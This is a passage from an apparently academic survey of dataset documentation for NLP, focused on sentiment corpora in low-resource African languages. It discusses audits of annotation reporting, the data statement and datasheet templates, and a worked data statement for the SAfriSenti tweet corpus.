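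A language with no datasets needs new ones, while a language whose datasets are unlisted or offline first needs catalogue entries and working links, which cost far less. If a catalogue wrongly shows no datasets for a language, a team that relies on it may pay for labels that already exist. Still, the total of 609 datasets doesn't mean that the 53 languages are well served. Indonesian alone accounts for 196 of them, and about a dozen languages have just one. The count also covers every task, so the 26 Setswana datasets could include very few that are useful for sentiment.

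### Hausa and Fongbe

A third way to count datasets gives a different total for Hausa. In *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) searched hosting sites such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and GitHub, along with Lanfrica, a catalogue of African language resources. They found over 60 resources containing Hausa, compared with 16 in Tan and Duan's citation search. The survey's figure is higher partly because it includes pretrained models and multilingual collections.

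Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers, has 18 resources. Hausa has three sentiment corpora in the survey (*AfriSenti*, *NaijaSenti* and *NollySenti*) and Fongbe has none. Adjovi and colleagues estimate that Hausa has about 7 million words of text and Fongbe about 170,000, a ratio of roughly 40 to 1. (Their breakdown by type of text adds up to only about 4 million words for Hausa, which would make the ratio nearer 24 to 1.)

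With these counts, the RDI is 9 for Fongbe (18 / 2) and about 0.6 for Hausa (60 / 94.4), so Fongbe would look 14 times better resourced. The index is useful for finding large languages with few catalogued datasets, but it is a poor guide to what a developer can build. Training a sentiment model takes about as many labelled texts for a language with 2 million speakers as for one with 90 million.

About 134,000 of the 170,000 Fongbe words come from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, whose terms prohibit machine-learning use. A developer who saw only the total would not know that this restriction leaves roughly 35,000 words.

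Adjovi and colleagues left out any resource whose description did not make clear its size, format and language, but they do not report how many they excluded. Under this rule, an undocumented dataset can be missing even from a survey written to help people find it. The researchers also read only the descriptions, not the files, so they could not detect text in the wrong language, as the auditors of web text did by reading samples.

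A dataset's description can also list more data than users can download. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, compared papers with the released data for 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. One repository listed 17,150 labelled tweets for detecting offensive language, but the folder meant to hold them did not exist. The paper for another dataset describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its makers had released only 300.

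### What authors report about annotators

Before trusting a corpus's labels, users need to know who labelled it and how. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often researchers report this information. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main NLP conferences and one journal between 2018 and 2025 for phrases such as "human annotation". This gave them 1,995 candidates, of which 1,603 described work by human annotators. Because one paper may describe several rounds of labelling with different people and instructions, they counted each round as a separate task, for a total of 2,667.

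There were too many papers to read closely on a normal budget, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fill in a 26-field form for each task. To test the model, they had at least two people fill in the same form for 41 papers and settle their differences by discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 between the model and the settled answers, and 0.59 between two people working separately. The model was about as reliable as a human reader, but neither was very reliable. On whether authors had released usable guidelines, for example, two people gave the same answer for only 66% of tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think people disagreed partly because the papers themselves are unclear.

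They summarise each task in a reporting score:

score = applicable details that the authors report / all details that apply to the task

Ten details apply to every task, including training, language proficiency and pay. Others apply only in some cases, so agreement between annotators, for instance, does not apply when one person labels each text. For sentiment and other subjective tasks, the list also includes annotators' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. If 17 details apply to a sentiment corpus and its makers report ten, the score is 10/17, or 0.59. If they report everything except those five personal details, the score is 12/17, or 0.71.

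The score gives every detail equal weight, so reporting annotators' pay adds as much as reporting how often they agreed. It also measures only whether a detail is reported, so a kappa of 0.20 gets the same credit as one of 0.90.

The table gives the share of tasks for which authors reported each detail. The last two columns compare the four years before 2022 with the four years from 2022 on. In 2022, the main NLP conferences introduced the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist, a set of questions about data, annotation and ethics that authors answer when they submit a paper.

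| Detail | All years | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Number of items labelled | 86% | 88% | 85% |
| Number of annotators per item | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Total number of annotators | 63% | 49% | 68% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 56% | 37% | 63% |
| A measure of agreement | 40% | 34% | 42% |
| Guidelines good enough to repeat the work | 34% | 20% | 40% |
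| Annotators' language proficiency | 24% | 18% | 26% |
| Training of annotators | 19% | 13% | 21% |
| Annotators' age | 5% | 1% | 7% |

(Some tasks have no agreement measure because only one person labelled each item, so the 40% understates how often authors report agreement when they can.)

Authors usually state how much their annotators labelled and where they recruited them, but much less often whether the annotators spoke the language well. For a corpus in Xitsonga or Twi, that is one of the first things a user needs to know. Papers on sentiment, hate speech and similar subjects reported this slightly more often, but fewer than 35% stated that annotators were native speakers, and their overall scores were no higher than those of other papers.

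### The checklist of 2022

Most rows of the table improved after 2022, and the share of tasks with usable guidelines doubled. But scores were already rising before the checklist existed. To separate the checklist's effect from this trend, Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend line to the scores for 2018 to 2021 and tested whether scores jumped in 2022 or began to rise at a different rate. They found a modest step up but no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and scores then rose more slowly than the earlier trend predicted.

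They suggest that the checklist may have written down habits that were already spreading, since NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar list in 2021. They also considered whether the slowdown came from a change in the kind of work. Papers increasingly use annotators to rate the output of language models, and authors document that work less thoroughly than they do new datasets. But scores for new datasets levelled off at about the same time, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

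The test is weak evidence either way. Four years is a short period for estimating a trend, and a steep rise cannot continue for long because the score cannot exceed 1. No comparable group of NLP conferences went without the checklist, so nobody can tell what would have happened without it.

The audit also does not show how well datasets for low-resource languages are documented, because its form did not record the language of the texts. The audit left out LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, where Muhammad and colleagues published *NaijaSenti*. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think the reporting rates they found may be higher than in the field as a whole, because their search favoured papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts.

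### Quality checks in dataset papers

An earlier audit did include LREC. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, which they found through Papers With Code, a website that listed datasets and the papers behind them. In 277 of these, the authors reported no human annotation at all. In 16 more, people only checked labels that software had produced. Klie and colleagues graded the work on quality in the papers that had human annotators:

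| Grade | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | about 25% | Most of: labelling in rounds with corrections, training, agreement, an estimated error rate, extensive checking |
| Sufficient | about 45% | Some of these, with at least some checking by people |
| Subpar | about 30% | No reported agreement, checking, error rate or other quality measure, beyond combining several people's labels |

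The 30% is thus a share of roughly 300 papers, not of all 591. The grades are based on what the papers report, so a team that trained its annotators carefully but never mentioned it could get the lowest grade. Many papers with that grade described the annotation very briefly or not at all. A user deciding whether to trust the labels can't distinguish careful but undocumented work from careless work.

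In 46% of the datasets that needed a rule for combining several labels into one, the authors did not clearly state the rule. In several cases, authors referred readers to an appendix that Klie and colleagues could not find. Different rules can give the same text different labels, as the *NaijaSenti* rule and a simple majority vote can do for a tweet. A user who doesn't know the rule cannot tell how many texts in the test set annotators disagreed on.

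Authors mentioned annotator training in 18% of the papers that Klie and colleagues audited and 19% of the tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited. The figures for guidelines were further apart, at 60% and 34% respectively, probably because Klie and colleagues also counted papers that only described the labels or showed a picture of the annotation screen, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues asked whether somebody could repeat the work.

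One author assigned all the grades in Klie and colleagues' study, going over the papers several times, so there is no measure of agreement between graders. The sample also leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues consider their results optimistic. The sample contains few datasets from shared competitions such as SemEval, where many researchers encountered *AfriSenti*.

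Even a well-documented dataset can be hard to judge for one of its languages. Onuoha and colleagues assessed each language in a dataset separately, calling it a slice. One hate speech corpus came with a full data statement, a structured description of its speakers and annotators. In its Kenyan slice, annotator agreement was only 0.13 on kappa, and about 8% of the texts were purely in Swahili. A reader who saw Swahili listed among the corpus's languages could assume both figures were much higher. *AfriSenti* has a similar gap, with no agreement figure reported for Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues had one person assess each slice, so their severity ratings are tentative, but anyone can check the figures they quote against the original papers.

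### Dates, licences and uses to avoid

Many users find a corpus on a hosting site, read the page beside the download button and start work without ever opening the paper. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin recorded what those pages contain for 25 popular datasets from each of four sites: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository. They marked each item of information as present, absent or not applicable.

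| Information on the download page | All 100 datasets | Hugging Face (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the data for | 95% | 92% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% | 48% |
| Recommended uses | 62% | 56% |
| How the data was collected | 53% | 52% |
| Sampling, cleaning or labelling | 39% | 32% |
| Period of collection | 19% | 4% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% | 8% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% | 0% |

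Only 19 of the 100 pages gave the period of collection, and only two, both on Hugging Face, listed uses to avoid. With a sample of this size, the true share for comparable datasets could be about 12% to 28% for the collection period and under 1% to 7% for uses to avoid, which is low in either case. Rondina and colleagues deliberately read only the download page, so the missing information may exist in a paper. The sample consists of popular datasets of many kinds, few of which resemble a small sentiment corpus.

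The template a site provides seems to make a large difference to what gets documented. Every Kaggle and OpenML page in the sample had summary statistics, and none of the Hugging Face pages did. Every Hugging Face page had information on updates, and no OpenML or UCI page did. Rondina and colleagues conclude that hosting sites could improve documentation by asking for it.

Newer studies measure different things, so they cannot show whether the 19% and the 2% have changed. In the largest, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets on 1 December 2025. Uploaders mostly declare a dataset's language and task themselves, so these details were missing more often than technical ones such as download counts. A Setswana corpus without a language tag will not appear when somebody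 filters the site for Setswana.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which develops a system for writing dataset cards automatically, found the same imbalance as Rondina and colleagues. The cards it examined were most complete on technical matters such as structure and collection, and weakest on limitations, privacy and legal questions. In a smaller check described in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), two doctoral students read the documentation of 16 evaluation resources. All 16 mentioned the intended users or setting, but none specified how a score relates to those users. A health ministry would need that information before using a tweet score to choose software for clinic messages.

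Some tools for measuring dataset documentation don't check for collection dates or warnings. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a review of 366 Arabic datasets for training chatbot-style models, gives a dataset card up to six points for its description, examples, authors, licence, paper and explanation of use, so a card could get full marks without either. *TEDI* (2025), a much longer list of indicators, does include limitations of use, versions and the removal of individual records.

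### What happens without the limits

A missing date can matter because models can do much worse on texts written after their training data, as Alim and colleagues found with the Bangla comments on the 2024 uprising. Someone who downloaded one phase of those comments without dates would have no reason to expect the drop, and might blame the model or the language.

Unstated limits also cause trouble when people reuse a corpus for a new purpose. Onuoha and colleagues found researchers using a sentiment corpus as data for AI safety work, although its makers had deleted offensive content during collection. A system trained on it to catch abuse would miss the worst examples. The corpus appears to be *AfriSenti*, the only sentiment corpus in their audit. Muhammad and colleagues describe the deletion for the Algerian Arabic tweets, but Onuoha and colleagues examined the Hausa and Swahili tweets,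 which the problem may not affect. Readers can debate this only because the makers recorded what they deleted and from which language.

The source of the texts matters just as much when a developer combines corpora. One Swahili hate speech dataset has 101,014 labelled items, but it is a relabelling of three earlier collections that were already in Onuoha and colleagues' audit. Counting those items as new would have made the amount of Swahili data look about four times larger than it was. A developer who trained a model on one of the earlier collections and tested it on the merged dataset would get too high a score, because some of the test texts would also be in the training data.

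## What data statements and datasheets ask for

Two templates cover most of the details that the audits found missing. Data statements describe collections of language, and datasheets describe datasets of any kind. The people building a corpus can fill in either template as they work. Others can fill in part of one later from the published paper and the data.

### The origin of data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the first template in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. They define a data statement as a description of a dataset that helps people judge how experimental results might generalise, where software built on the data is suitable, and what biases that software might have. They took the idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard information about the people they study. NLP papers usually described the annotation carefully and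 named the type of text, but rarely described the speakers. Some did not even name the language. In two surveys of conference papers that Bender and Friedman cite, between 33% and 81% of papers left it out. (It always appeared to be English.)

They were particularly concerned about what they call emergent bias, which appears when people build a system for one group and use it for another. In an invented example, a hospital in the American Midwest develops software that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it. The software works badly there, and doctors order unnecessary tests. Its language identification component had learned English only from edited American and British text, so it discarded most of the relevant tweets as "not English". If that component had come with a data statement, the hospital's technicians could have spotted the mismatch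 beforehand. Real tools have made similar mistakes, for example with Serbian tweets written in Latin letters.

Bender and Friedman also wrote a data statement for an existing dataset of about 19,000 English tweets labelled for hate speech, using information from the researcher who made it. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, and 12 of the 16 expert annotators gave Danish as their only native language. A user might notice the show by reading the tweets, but could not work out the annotators' native language from them. Bender and Friedman could only guess roughly at the age and ethnicity of the people who wrote the tweets, and they stated that they had no direct information about gender.

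### The 17 elements of Version 3

The first data statement template had nine elements, and the current one, Version 3, has 17. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) explain in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* why each of the 17 matters, what to include and how to write it.

| | Element | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Header | Title, makers, version and citation of the dataset and of the statement |
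| 2 | Executive summary | 60–100 words on purpose, language varieties and size |
| 3 | Curation rationale | What the dataset is for, which texts it contains and why |
| 4 | Documentation for source datasets | Links to the records of any earlier datasets it reuses |
| 5 | Language varieties | A standard language code and a description in words |
| 6 | Language user demographic | The people who wrote, spoke or signed the texts |
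| 7 | Annotator demographic | The people who labelled the texts or wrote the guidelines |
| 8 | Linguistic situation and text characteristics | When, where and for whom people produced the texts, with genre and topic |
| 9 | Preprocessing and data formatting | Every change to the texts, in order, with the tools used |
| 10 | Capture quality | Faults in recording or downloading the texts |
| 11 | Limitations | Problems the makers could not fully solve |
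| 12 | Metadata | Links to the guidelines, the annotation process and agreement scores |
| 13 | Disclosure and ethical review | Funding, consent, pay and conflicts of interest |
| 14 | Distribution | Where people can get the dataset and on what terms |
| 15 | Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how people can report errors or ask for removal |
| 16 | Other | Anything the other elements leave out |
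| 17 | Glossary | Technical and cultural terms |

Under curation rationale, makers state the dataset's purpose and their goals in choosing texts. If they selected the texts from a larger collection, they name each keyword or filter and the reason for it. If the dataset contains several categories of text, they state the amount of each. For *NaijaSenti*, a full entry would include the number of tweets from each kind of search.

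A language code alone rarely describes a corpus's language well enough. Codes can distinguish Setswana in South Africa (tn-ZA) from Setswana in Botswana (tn-BW) and can record the script, so the code for an Algerian Arabic corpus could show that it contains only Arabic letters. They cannot record much about dialect or language mixing, so McMillan-Major and Bender also want a description as specific as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". For translated text, makers describe both languages, so the entry for the Yorùbá reviews in *NollySenti* would also describe the English they were translated from.

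The language-user entry covers age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status, first languages, proficiency, speech or signing disorders, and the number of different people. Makers of tweet corpora seldom know most of this. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend that corpus makers use studies of the wider population, such as surveys of who uses the platform, rather than guess each writer's gender from a name. They also recommend reporting ranges for the whole dataset to protect people in small communities. The makers of a tweet corpus can count the different accounts, which would show whether a few accounts dominate. Nobody else can check this once the makers have replaced the usernames.

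The annotator entry covers nearly the same details, plus relevant training. Readers can use it mainly to compare the annotators with the writers. If the annotators of a Twi corpus are all over fifty and most of the writers are students, readers have reason to suspect that some playful insults are labelled negative. If software produced the labels, the corpus makers describe the people behind its training data as far as they can. They can usually say very little about those people if the software is a commercial language model.

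The linguistic situation includes the time and place of writing, the date of collection, whether people wrote spontaneously or edited their text, whom they were addressing, and what else they were looking at. The dates of writing and collection can be years apart if the search returned old tweets. A tweet about a photograph may make no sense to an annotator who sees only the words, so a team that removed images or links would mention that here.

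Capture quality once meant the quality of sound and video recordings. It now also covers unreliable connections to a platform and errors in converting images to text. The makers of a corpus released as tweet IDs could use it to record how many tweets had disappeared by a given date.

Dataset makers record problems under limitations as they occur, along with what they did about them and what effect remains. The *AfriSenti* team's account of its difficulties with Oromo annotation is a good example. A reader who sees it beside the low agreement score knows to treat any result on the Oromo test set with suspicion.

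Dataset makers should write "unknown" where information is missing, and McMillan-Major and Bender stress that such gaps are no reason to skip the document. They also want every paper that discusses the dataset or its uses to include the executive summary, since many readers will see only a score.

### From describing a corpus to planning one

McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe in *Data Statements* how the nine elements became 15 in Version 2, published in 2021. In May 2020, 38 NLP practitioners from 16 countries met online for three days to write statements for 29 datasets of their own. One person wrote while another, who did not know the dataset, asked questions. The organisers then looked for where the template had failed. Some participants had used the recording-quality element to describe data that disappears when links break, so the team widened its scope. Participants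 also asked for elements on limitations, preprocessing and ethical review. In all, the team added seven elements and merged two. It then compared its draft with the datasheet questions and, as a result, rewrote parts of five elements but added none.

Version 3 adds distribution and maintenance, for a total of 17 elements. It also replaces "speaker" with "language user", which covers people who sign. The larger change is when makers should write the statement. In Version 1, Bender and Friedman wanted it written at or close to the time the dataset was created. A workshop participant pointed out that some information is easier to get then than later, and Version 2 advised teams to plan for details such as demographics. In Version 3, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting the elements before collecting anything and revising them as the work goes on. They worded questions such as "What texts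 are included?" so that a team can use them to plan a corpus and a user can learn from the answers what the finished corpus contains.

Some details about a tweet corpus exist only if somebody saves them while the corpus is being built. A team that does not log which search found each tweet probably cannot reconstruct this a year later. To report annotators' ages, a team has to ask for them, and may need an ethics board's approval first.

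Version 3 also involves language communities, drawing on McMillan-Major's doctoral research on Deaf and Indigenous communities. It asks dataset makers to consult a community about which demographic categories make sense locally, how it wants its language described, how to credit its members, and what licence suits material of cultural value. One model for such a licence is the Kaitiakitanga licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing the statement both in the language of the dataset and in a more widely used one, and setting up a process for removing data on request. Such a process would have suited the Kanien'kéha recordings, where the community objected to using the voices of people who had died.

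These steps suit recordings made for a project better than tweets, because a team can hardly consult thousands of tweet writers. A team collecting tweets could still ask a group of speakers of the language to review its search terms and label definitions, or to say which topics it should avoid.

### The questions in a datasheet

Electronics manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the same for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. Dataset makers answer about 50 questions in seven groups.

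| Group | Subject | Most relevant questions for a tweet corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, why, and who paid | Did the makers have a specific task in mind? |
| Composition | What the dataset contains | Is it a sample, and did anyone check whether the sample is representative? Does it rely on outside resources? |
| Collection process | How, when and by whom; notice and consent | What was the sampling strategy? Did people write the texts in the same period as the collection? |
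| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Changes to the data | Did the makers keep the raw text? |
| Uses | Past, possible and unsuitable uses | For which tasks should nobody use it? |
| Distribution | Access, licences and legal restrictions | Has a third party, such as the platform, restricted the data? |
| Maintenance | Contacts, corrections and updates | Will older versions remain available? |

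Gebru and colleagues distinguish deterministic sampling from probabilistic sampling, in which each item has a known chance of selection. Most tweet corpora use neither in a pure form. *AfriSenti* collected the tweets returned by searches for places and words, so nobody knows what chance a given Hausa tweet had of being included. An honest answer to the datasheet question about representativeness would usually be that nobody checked. That answer is still useful, because readers then know there is no evidence that a score on the corpus holds for Hausa tweets in general.

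The question about outside resources covers whether they will continue to exist unchanged, whether there is an official archive of the complete dataset, and whether restrictions or fees apply. For a corpus released as tweet IDs, tweets disappear over time, there is probably no official archive, and X restricts sharing and charges for each post.

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the stages of the work. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones, which dataset makers can answer without making a legal judgment.

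The two templates overlap heavily, but each covers some topics in more detail than the other. A datasheet has no question about dialect or the annotators' native language, though Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that makers of language datasets may want to add these details. A data statement has no separate question about how to divide the texts into training and test sets, or about tasks to avoid. Makers of a sentiment corpus could use a data statement and add this information under "Other".

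### A datasheet for film reviews

Gebru and colleagues filled in an example datasheet for a well-known sentiment corpus of 2,000 English film reviews. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University released the first version, with 1,400 reviews, in 2002. Gebru and colleagues chose the corpus largely because its makers had documented it unusually well, and they took their answers from the published papers and notes.

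Some of the datasheet's answers help users interpret scores on the corpus. The reviews come from an internet newsgroup, with at most 20 positive and 20 negative reviews by any one author. The datasheet describes the sample as otherwise arbitrary, and nobody tested whether it was representative. Software read each label from the reviewer's star rating and sometimes missed a half star, so some labels are wrong. On a five-star scale, Pang and Lee counted four or more stars as positive and two or fewer as negative, and discarded the rest. A high score on this corpus therefore applies to reviews with a clear verdict, as does a high score on *NollySenti*, which also excludes middling ratings.

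Other answers are simply "Unknown". They include when the reviews were collected, who collected them, whether those people were paid, and whether anyone carried out an ethical review. A user cannot say what period of film reviewing a score represents, only that the first 1,400 reviews date from 2002 or earlier. (The datasheet dates the 2,000-review version to 2014, probably a slip for 2004, the year of the paper that Gebru and colleagues cite for it.)

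Under "Uses", Gebru and colleagues warn in two sentences that systems trained on the reviews may not work on other kinds of text, and that nobody should use them for consequential decisions about people without further checks. Most of the download pages that Rondina and colleagues examined had no such warning.

### Nutrition labels and dataset cards

Data statements and datasheets can run to many pages, and other formats are shorter.

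| Format | Modelled on | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Descriptions of participants in social and medical research | 17 elements, one of them a short summary |
| Datasheet | Datasheets for electronic components | About 50 questions in seven groups |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | Labels on packaged food | Brief standard summary for experts and non-experts |
| Dataset card | Data statements and datasheets | Page on a hosting site, usually with searchable fields and free text |

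The Dataset Nutrition Label summarises at a glance how a dataset was built and what it contains. Its makers later added intended uses. The format suits figures, such as the number of tweets and the share of each label, better than explanations, such as how searching by emoticon affects the kind of tweet a corpus contains. Some other labels contain only figures that software calculates. McMillan-Major and colleagues and Gebru and colleagues both argue against automating their own formats, because writing the answers is meant to make people think about their data.

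Dataset cards are the format most users will meet. On Hugging Face, the fields at the top of a card let people search by task, language, size and licence. Data Science for Social Impact's *setswana-sentiment* page, for example, lists text classification, "Tswana", 1,000 to 10,000 items and a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows reuse with credit. The page holds 3,555 tweets with details for each annotator, and they appear to be from the corpus of Abdulmumin and colleagues. The fields don't show whether the tweets came from South Africa or Botswana. That information belongs in the free text below, where the uploader decides how much to write.

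### Documenting a corpus after release

Researchers can still document a corpus after its release. Bandy and Vincent (2021) call the backlog of poorly described but popular datasets "documentation debt", and in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* they wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books by self-published authors. Its makers had described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. BookCorpus helped to train many language models, including BERT, the English model that Yimam and colleagues fine-tuned on Hausa comments.

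Bandy and Vincent counted and compared the files in BookCorpus and found only 7,185 different books, although its makers had reported 11,038. They also found that 98 files were empty. Romance made up 26% of the collection, counting duplicates, compared with 16% of the books listed on the source website in 2021. Many books carried notices forbidding redistribution.

Bandy and Vincent could not answer every question from the files. They marked the period of collection and the people who did the work as unknown, and could say only that an ethical review was unlikely. The makers had stopped distributing BookCorpus, and Bandy and Vincent obtained a copy through a security flaw in the makers' website. Anyone documenting an old corpus can examine its contents, but usually needs the makers to explain how the text was collected.

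### A data statement for SAfriSenti

The same approach works for a sentiment corpus in low-resource languages. Mabokela and Schlippe (2022) introduced SAfriSenti in *A Sentiment Corpus for South African Under-Resourced Languages in a Multilingual Context*. It contains tweets in English, Sepedi (also called Northern Sotho) and Setswana, and the emoji labelling experiment described earlier used tweets from it. The statement below relies only on the 2022 paper, so its makers may have answers that the paper leaves out. An executive summary of the recommended length could read:

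SAfriSenti is a collection of 40,639 tweets in English, Sepedi and Setswana, labelled positive, negative or neutral, for training and testing sentiment software. About 36% mix English with Sepedi or Setswana. The makers searched Twitter for trending topics and for tweets with emoticons. Three native speakers of each language labelled the tweets, and the majority label became the gold label. The paper doesn't give collection dates, an agreement score, a licence or any information about the people who wrote the tweets.

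The table covers all 17 elements. "Partly" means that the paper gives some of the information that Version 3 asks for.

| Element | What the paper records | Status | What a user cannot claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Header | Title, two named makers, 2022; no version number | Partly | That two studies used the same tweets |
| 2. Executive summary | Enough to write the one above | Answered | – |
| 3. Curation rationale | Purpose; search by trending keywords, hashtags and emoticons. No list of terms, and no account of how the makers chose these tweets from over 250,000 | Partly | That a score holds for tweets on everyday subjects or without emoticons |
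| 4. Source datasets | None; tweets came directly from Twitter | Answered | – |
| 5. Language varieties | Three languages, with mixing; no dialects or search area | Partly | That a score holds for Setswana in Botswana |
| 6. Language user demographic | Nothing | Unknown | That the writers resemble speakers in general, or that a few accounts do not dominate |
| 7. Annotator demographic | Three native speakers per language with technical and linguistic backgrounds, trained on 150 tweets; no age, gender or region | Partly | That other speakers would read the tweets in the same way |
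| 8. Linguistic situation | Public tweets on trending topics; no dates | Partly | That a score holds for any particular year |
| 9. Preprocessing | Six steps in order; no list of expanded abbreviations, and nothing on whether the raw text is included | Partly | That repeating the steps would give identical text |
| 10. Capture quality | Language identification by word frequency, because Twitter had no filter for Sepedi or Setswana; no error rate | Partly | That the search found most kinds of Sepedi and Setswana tweet |
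| 11. Limitations | Spelling, tone, ambiguity and cultural knowledge; nothing on who uses Twitter | Partly | That the makers consider the corpus suitable for other text |
| 12. Metadata | Label definitions and voting rule; no agreement score | Partly | That the gold labels are reliable |
| 13. Disclosure and ethical review | Funding from South Africa's National Research Foundation; nothing on review, consent or pay | Partly | That an ethics board approved the work |
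| 14. Distribution | A promise to release the data; no link or licence | Unknown | That they may share the tweets or use them commercially |
| 15. Maintenance | Contact addresses and a plan to add languages; no process for corrections or removal | Partly | That the corpus leaves out tweets their writers have deleted |
| 16. Other | Sentiment lexicons and word-part taggers for Sepedi and Setswana | Answered | – |
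| 17. Glossary | Definitions of labels; no rule for how much English makes a tweet mixed | Partly | That its share of mixed tweets is comparable with that of *NaijaSenti* |

Some of these gaps affect scores more than the table shows. Mabokela and Schlippe state that they collected only tweets with emoticons, but later write that "some" tweets in the corpus contain them. If the first statement is right, the corpus cannot be used to measure how well a system handles the many tweets without emoticons. They also removed tweets with fewer than five words, which further narrows the range of tweets covered.

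A program also suggested labels for the tweets from their emoticons and a sentiment lexicon, and people then verified them. This suggests that the annotators saw the program's choices. If so, the gold labels partly follow the emoticons, and the later experiment by Mabokela and colleagues probably overestimated the accuracy of labelling by emoji. When a tweet was partly positive and partly negative, a score from the lexicon decided its label. A system that relies on a similar lexicon would have an unfair advantage on those tweets.

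The missing agreement score is probably the most serious gap. With three labels per tweet, Mabokela and Schlippe could calculate one without new annotation. Unlike the *NaijaSenti* team, they used a simple majority even when one annotator chose the opposite sentiment to the other two. They discarded tweets on which all three still disagreed after a second look, along with proverbs, idioms and sarcastic tweets whose sentiment was unclear without context. They do not say how many they discarded, so a user cannot tell how much difficult material is missing from the test.

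The paper does record language mixing in some detail. One mixed tweet, "how do you guys know so much, le tshaba maphodisa", ends with the Sepedi for "you are running away from the police" and has a negative label. Mabokela and Schlippe report that 36.6% of the tweets are mixed, but their totals of 14,692 mixed tweets and 25,947 in one language give 36.2%. The difference comes from the Setswana–English tweets, for which the paper gives a total of 2,862 although the three classes add up to 3,130. Labelling all of these tweets positive would give 52% accuracy by the first count and 48% by the second, so a user could not be sure how far a score of 55% was above that baseline.

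About 47% of the English tweets are negative, compared with 30% of the Sepedi and 28% of the Setswana ones. These shares are not enough to conclude that South Africans complain more in English than in their other languages, because the search terms may have covered different subjects. Native speakers supplied the trending terms, and the paper does not show whether the subjects were the same for each language. If the English terms concerned a scandal and the Setswana terms a music award, the shares would differ in this way.

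Other people with the data could fill some of the gaps by recounting the mixed tweets, looking for emoticons and searching for duplicates, as Bandy and Vincent did with books. If the release included tweet IDs, they could also work out when each tweet was posted, because the ID encodes the time. The search terms, the discarded tweets and the annotators' backgrounds would have to come from Mabokela and Schlippe.

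## Whether dataset documentation works and what it costs

A data statement is useful only if it changes a reader's decisions, and there is little direct evidence on whether this happens. One small experiment tested whether a datasheet affects what engineers notice in a dataset, and one large study compared dataset cards with download counts. Neither was specifically about sentiment corpora.

### An experiment with 23 engineers

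In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a task with built-in ethical problems. A fictional chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. All of the participants received 171 photographs as possible training data, in which Boyd had deliberately over-represented men (71%) and people who looked white (89%). Eleven participants, picked at random, also received a datasheet acknowledging that the source of the photographs was mostly male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication.

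Participants spent about 25 minutes making a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about the plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
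| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the participants with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without. Boyd reports the counts without a significance test. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, random assignment alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time if the datasheet made no difference. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 40 people in each group.

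The details of the sessions suggest an effect more strongly than the counts do. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Some thought of bias while reading plain descriptions, such as how the photographs were sampled. This is encouraging because most of a data statement consists of such descriptions. The one participant who never mentioned an issue had not opened the datasheet.

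Boyd suggests that both groups may instead have noticed the problems equally often, and that the datasheet made the problems seem relevant enough to mention. Getting engineers to mention problems would still be useful at work. Boyd also coded the transcripts while watching recordings that showed who had a datasheet, so expectations could have influenced the counts. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds, and engineers may be slower to notice a problem with dialect.

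All four participants who suggested looking for a different dataset had a datasheet. This result is the closest to the problem of single-source corpora because it concerns whether the data suits the task, but four people are very few. Boyd also found wide agreement that the photographs would differ from the shops' camera footage, but did not compare participants with and without datasheets on this point. The difference between a posed photograph and security video is easy to see, while it is much harder to tell from a tweet whether its writer lives in South Africa or Botswana.

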